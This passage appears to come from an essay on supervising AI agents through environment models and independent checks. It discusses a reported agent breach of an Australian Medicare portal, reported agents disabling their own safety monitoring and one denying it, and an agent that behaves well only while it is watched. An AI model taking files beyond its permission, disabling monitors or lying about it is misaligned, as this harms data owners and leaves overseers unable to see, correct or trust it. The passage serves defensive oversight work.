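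The direct harm appears to have been small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data were aggregated statistics and the agent had accessed no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network.

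If an analyst had modelled the research task beforehand, the hierarchy might have included an accurate report as the purpose, a budget for computing time, and the portal as a source of published figures. The agent could have satisfied all of these constraints during the breach, producing an accurate report within budget, because the fault lay in how it obtained the data.

One constraint that should have prevented the breach was the rule against taking files that are not public. This is an intentional constraint, so an agent can break it, and it is so obvious that an analyst might not think to write it down. The legal position was also unsettled. Xinhua reports that a government taskforce would investigate whether the breach was illegal and whether current laws are adequate.

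The second constraint was the portal's software, which should have refused access to the non-public files but had a vulnerability. Software can contain mistakes, unlike a physical law such as the conservation of mass, but a software limit can look just as firm on a diagram because ordinary users never get past it. A payment service that rejects refunds without a warehouse scan could contain mistakes too, so the shop should keep comparing refunds with scans even if the software is meant to prevent mismatches.

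The best reply is for the analyst to draw the boundary around everything the agent can reach, not just what it needs for its task. This fits the spirit of the original method, which records a house's windows as well as its front door. Engineers could send all of the agent's internet traffic through a gateway that allows only approved websites, and the display could show every refused request. Refusals can warn an overseer even when a limit holds. In the Medicare case, the agent's failed attempts at the first institution could have shown that it was looking for non-public data.

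But a list of approved websites might not have prevented the breach. The portal publishes statistics on medical spending, so a reasonable person could have approved it. Services Australia was better placed to check, because it knew which files were public and could have compared them with the files that left its server. That check also depends on a model of the environment, but the website's owner would hold that model, not the agent's overseer.

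### Interference with the monitoring

A language-model agent may be able to change the software that people use to supervise it, whereas a leak in a tank does not usually disconnect the level gauge. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

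An alarm that has stopped receiving data may look the same as one that has not been triggered, which is a serious problem for any display. Overseers cannot rely on the agent's assurance that the monitoring is working, because that assurance may be false.

Analysts can respond to this problem by treating the monitoring as part of the environment and checking it as they check the payments. For example, a monitor could send a signal every minute to a separate computer that the agent cannot change. The computer should receive 1,440 signals a day. If it receives only 1,380, the monitor was off or disconnected for about an hour in total.

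The overseer could also compare two independent counts of running agents. If a cloud provider's records show 40 and the monitoring system lists 39, one agent is running without supervision. The overseer can stop it without knowing whether an engineer, a software fault or the agent itself caused the gap.

These checks have weaknesses too. A monitor can send its signals on time and still receive incomplete data. The shop could test for this by passing a known bad refund through the system and seeing whether the alarm goes off. The separate computer stays out of the agent's reach only while its access controls work, and the Medicare breach shows that such controls can fail. A stock count or a phone call to the warehouse is slower, but it doesn't depend on the same software.

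### Identical behaviour and different aims

Even with perfect records and reliable monitoring, an overseer may not be able to predict what an agent will do. Simon's parable of the ant helps to explain why. Suppose two ants start from the same place and must pass through the same gap between two dunes, but one lives to the left of the gap and the other to the right. They may take the same path round the same pebbles until they reach the gap, so an observer with a perfect map of the beach could not tell from their paths which ant will turn left.

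Two refund agents could be alike in the same way. Suppose training has led one agent to pay only when the customer has returned the goods, and another to pay whenever the payment will not cause a mismatch on the overseer's display. While the display works, both make the same payments and satisfy every constraint. If the display fails for a day, the first still pays only for returned goods, while the second pays everyone who asks.

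More observations of normal days would not distinguish them. An agent with an error rate of *p* has this chance of getting 1,000 independent refunds right in a row:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. After 1,000 correct refunds, an overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, provided future refunds arise in the same mix of circumstances. If the display worked throughout those 1,000 refunds, they provide no evidence about the error rate when the display fails.

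According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents did this because they followed instructions overzealously or because they tended to evade monitoring. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, and as with the refund that the agent split into two payments, the behaviour alone does not show which fix would last.

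This uncertainty about the agent's aim limits forecasts more than it limits the detection of present harm. The overseer can detect harm by comparing what happened with what should have happened. Sixty refunds without returned goods are wrong whatever the agent's aim. The aim affects detection mainly when it leads the agent to falsify records or interfere with monitoring, and independent measurements offer some protection against that. Forecasting requires the overseer to reason from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, where agents with different aims may act differently.

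An overseer who cannot predict what the refund agent will do may still be able to work out the most it can do from the limits in its environment. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the agent can pay out no more than $70,000 in a week, whatever its aim. If the overseer checks the payments every evening and can stop the agent, it can pay out no more than $10,000 before someone steps in.

This reply is strongest for agents with few powers. A spending limit does not cap the harm from a misleading message or a leaked password. For an agent that can use the whole internet, the worst case may be too broad to be useful. The calculation also assumes that the software enforces the limit correctly. The overseer would need tests in unfamiliar situations or reliable evidence from inside the neural network to predict how the agent will act within those limits.

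### When detection comes too late

A display that eventually reveals a fault may still fail to prevent harm. Prevention requires that:

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm occurs

The Medicare breach shows how long the left-hand side can be. Information Age gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
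| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing a vast number of past agent runs. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma says the main lesson is how slowly it was detected. He warns that organisations should assume they cannot see such behaviour in real time without dedicated monitoring of their agents' actions.

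The agent retrieved the files on the morning of the breach, so even a check that evening would have come too late to stop it. But with that check, Services Australia could have repaired the portal almost three months earlier, leaving less time for anyone else to exploit the same weakness.

In the refund shop, the same fault can be preventable or not, depending on how the shop makes its payments and keeps its records:

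| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The display reveals the fault in time | The agent approves two refunds for one order, and the shop holds all payments until an evening check | The overseer can cancel the second payment |
| The display reveals the fault too late | The agent approves the same two refunds, but the money leaves immediately | The evening check finds the mismatch after the payment |
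| The display cannot reveal the fault | The agent tells a customer, wrongly, that the time limit for returns has passed | The customer sends nothing back, so refunds and returns still match |

Holding payments until the evening moves some faults from the second row to the first, but makes customers wait a few hours. The shop could find some of the misleading replies by having a person compare a sample of messages with the returns policy, but by then some customers may already have thrown away goods they were entitled to return.
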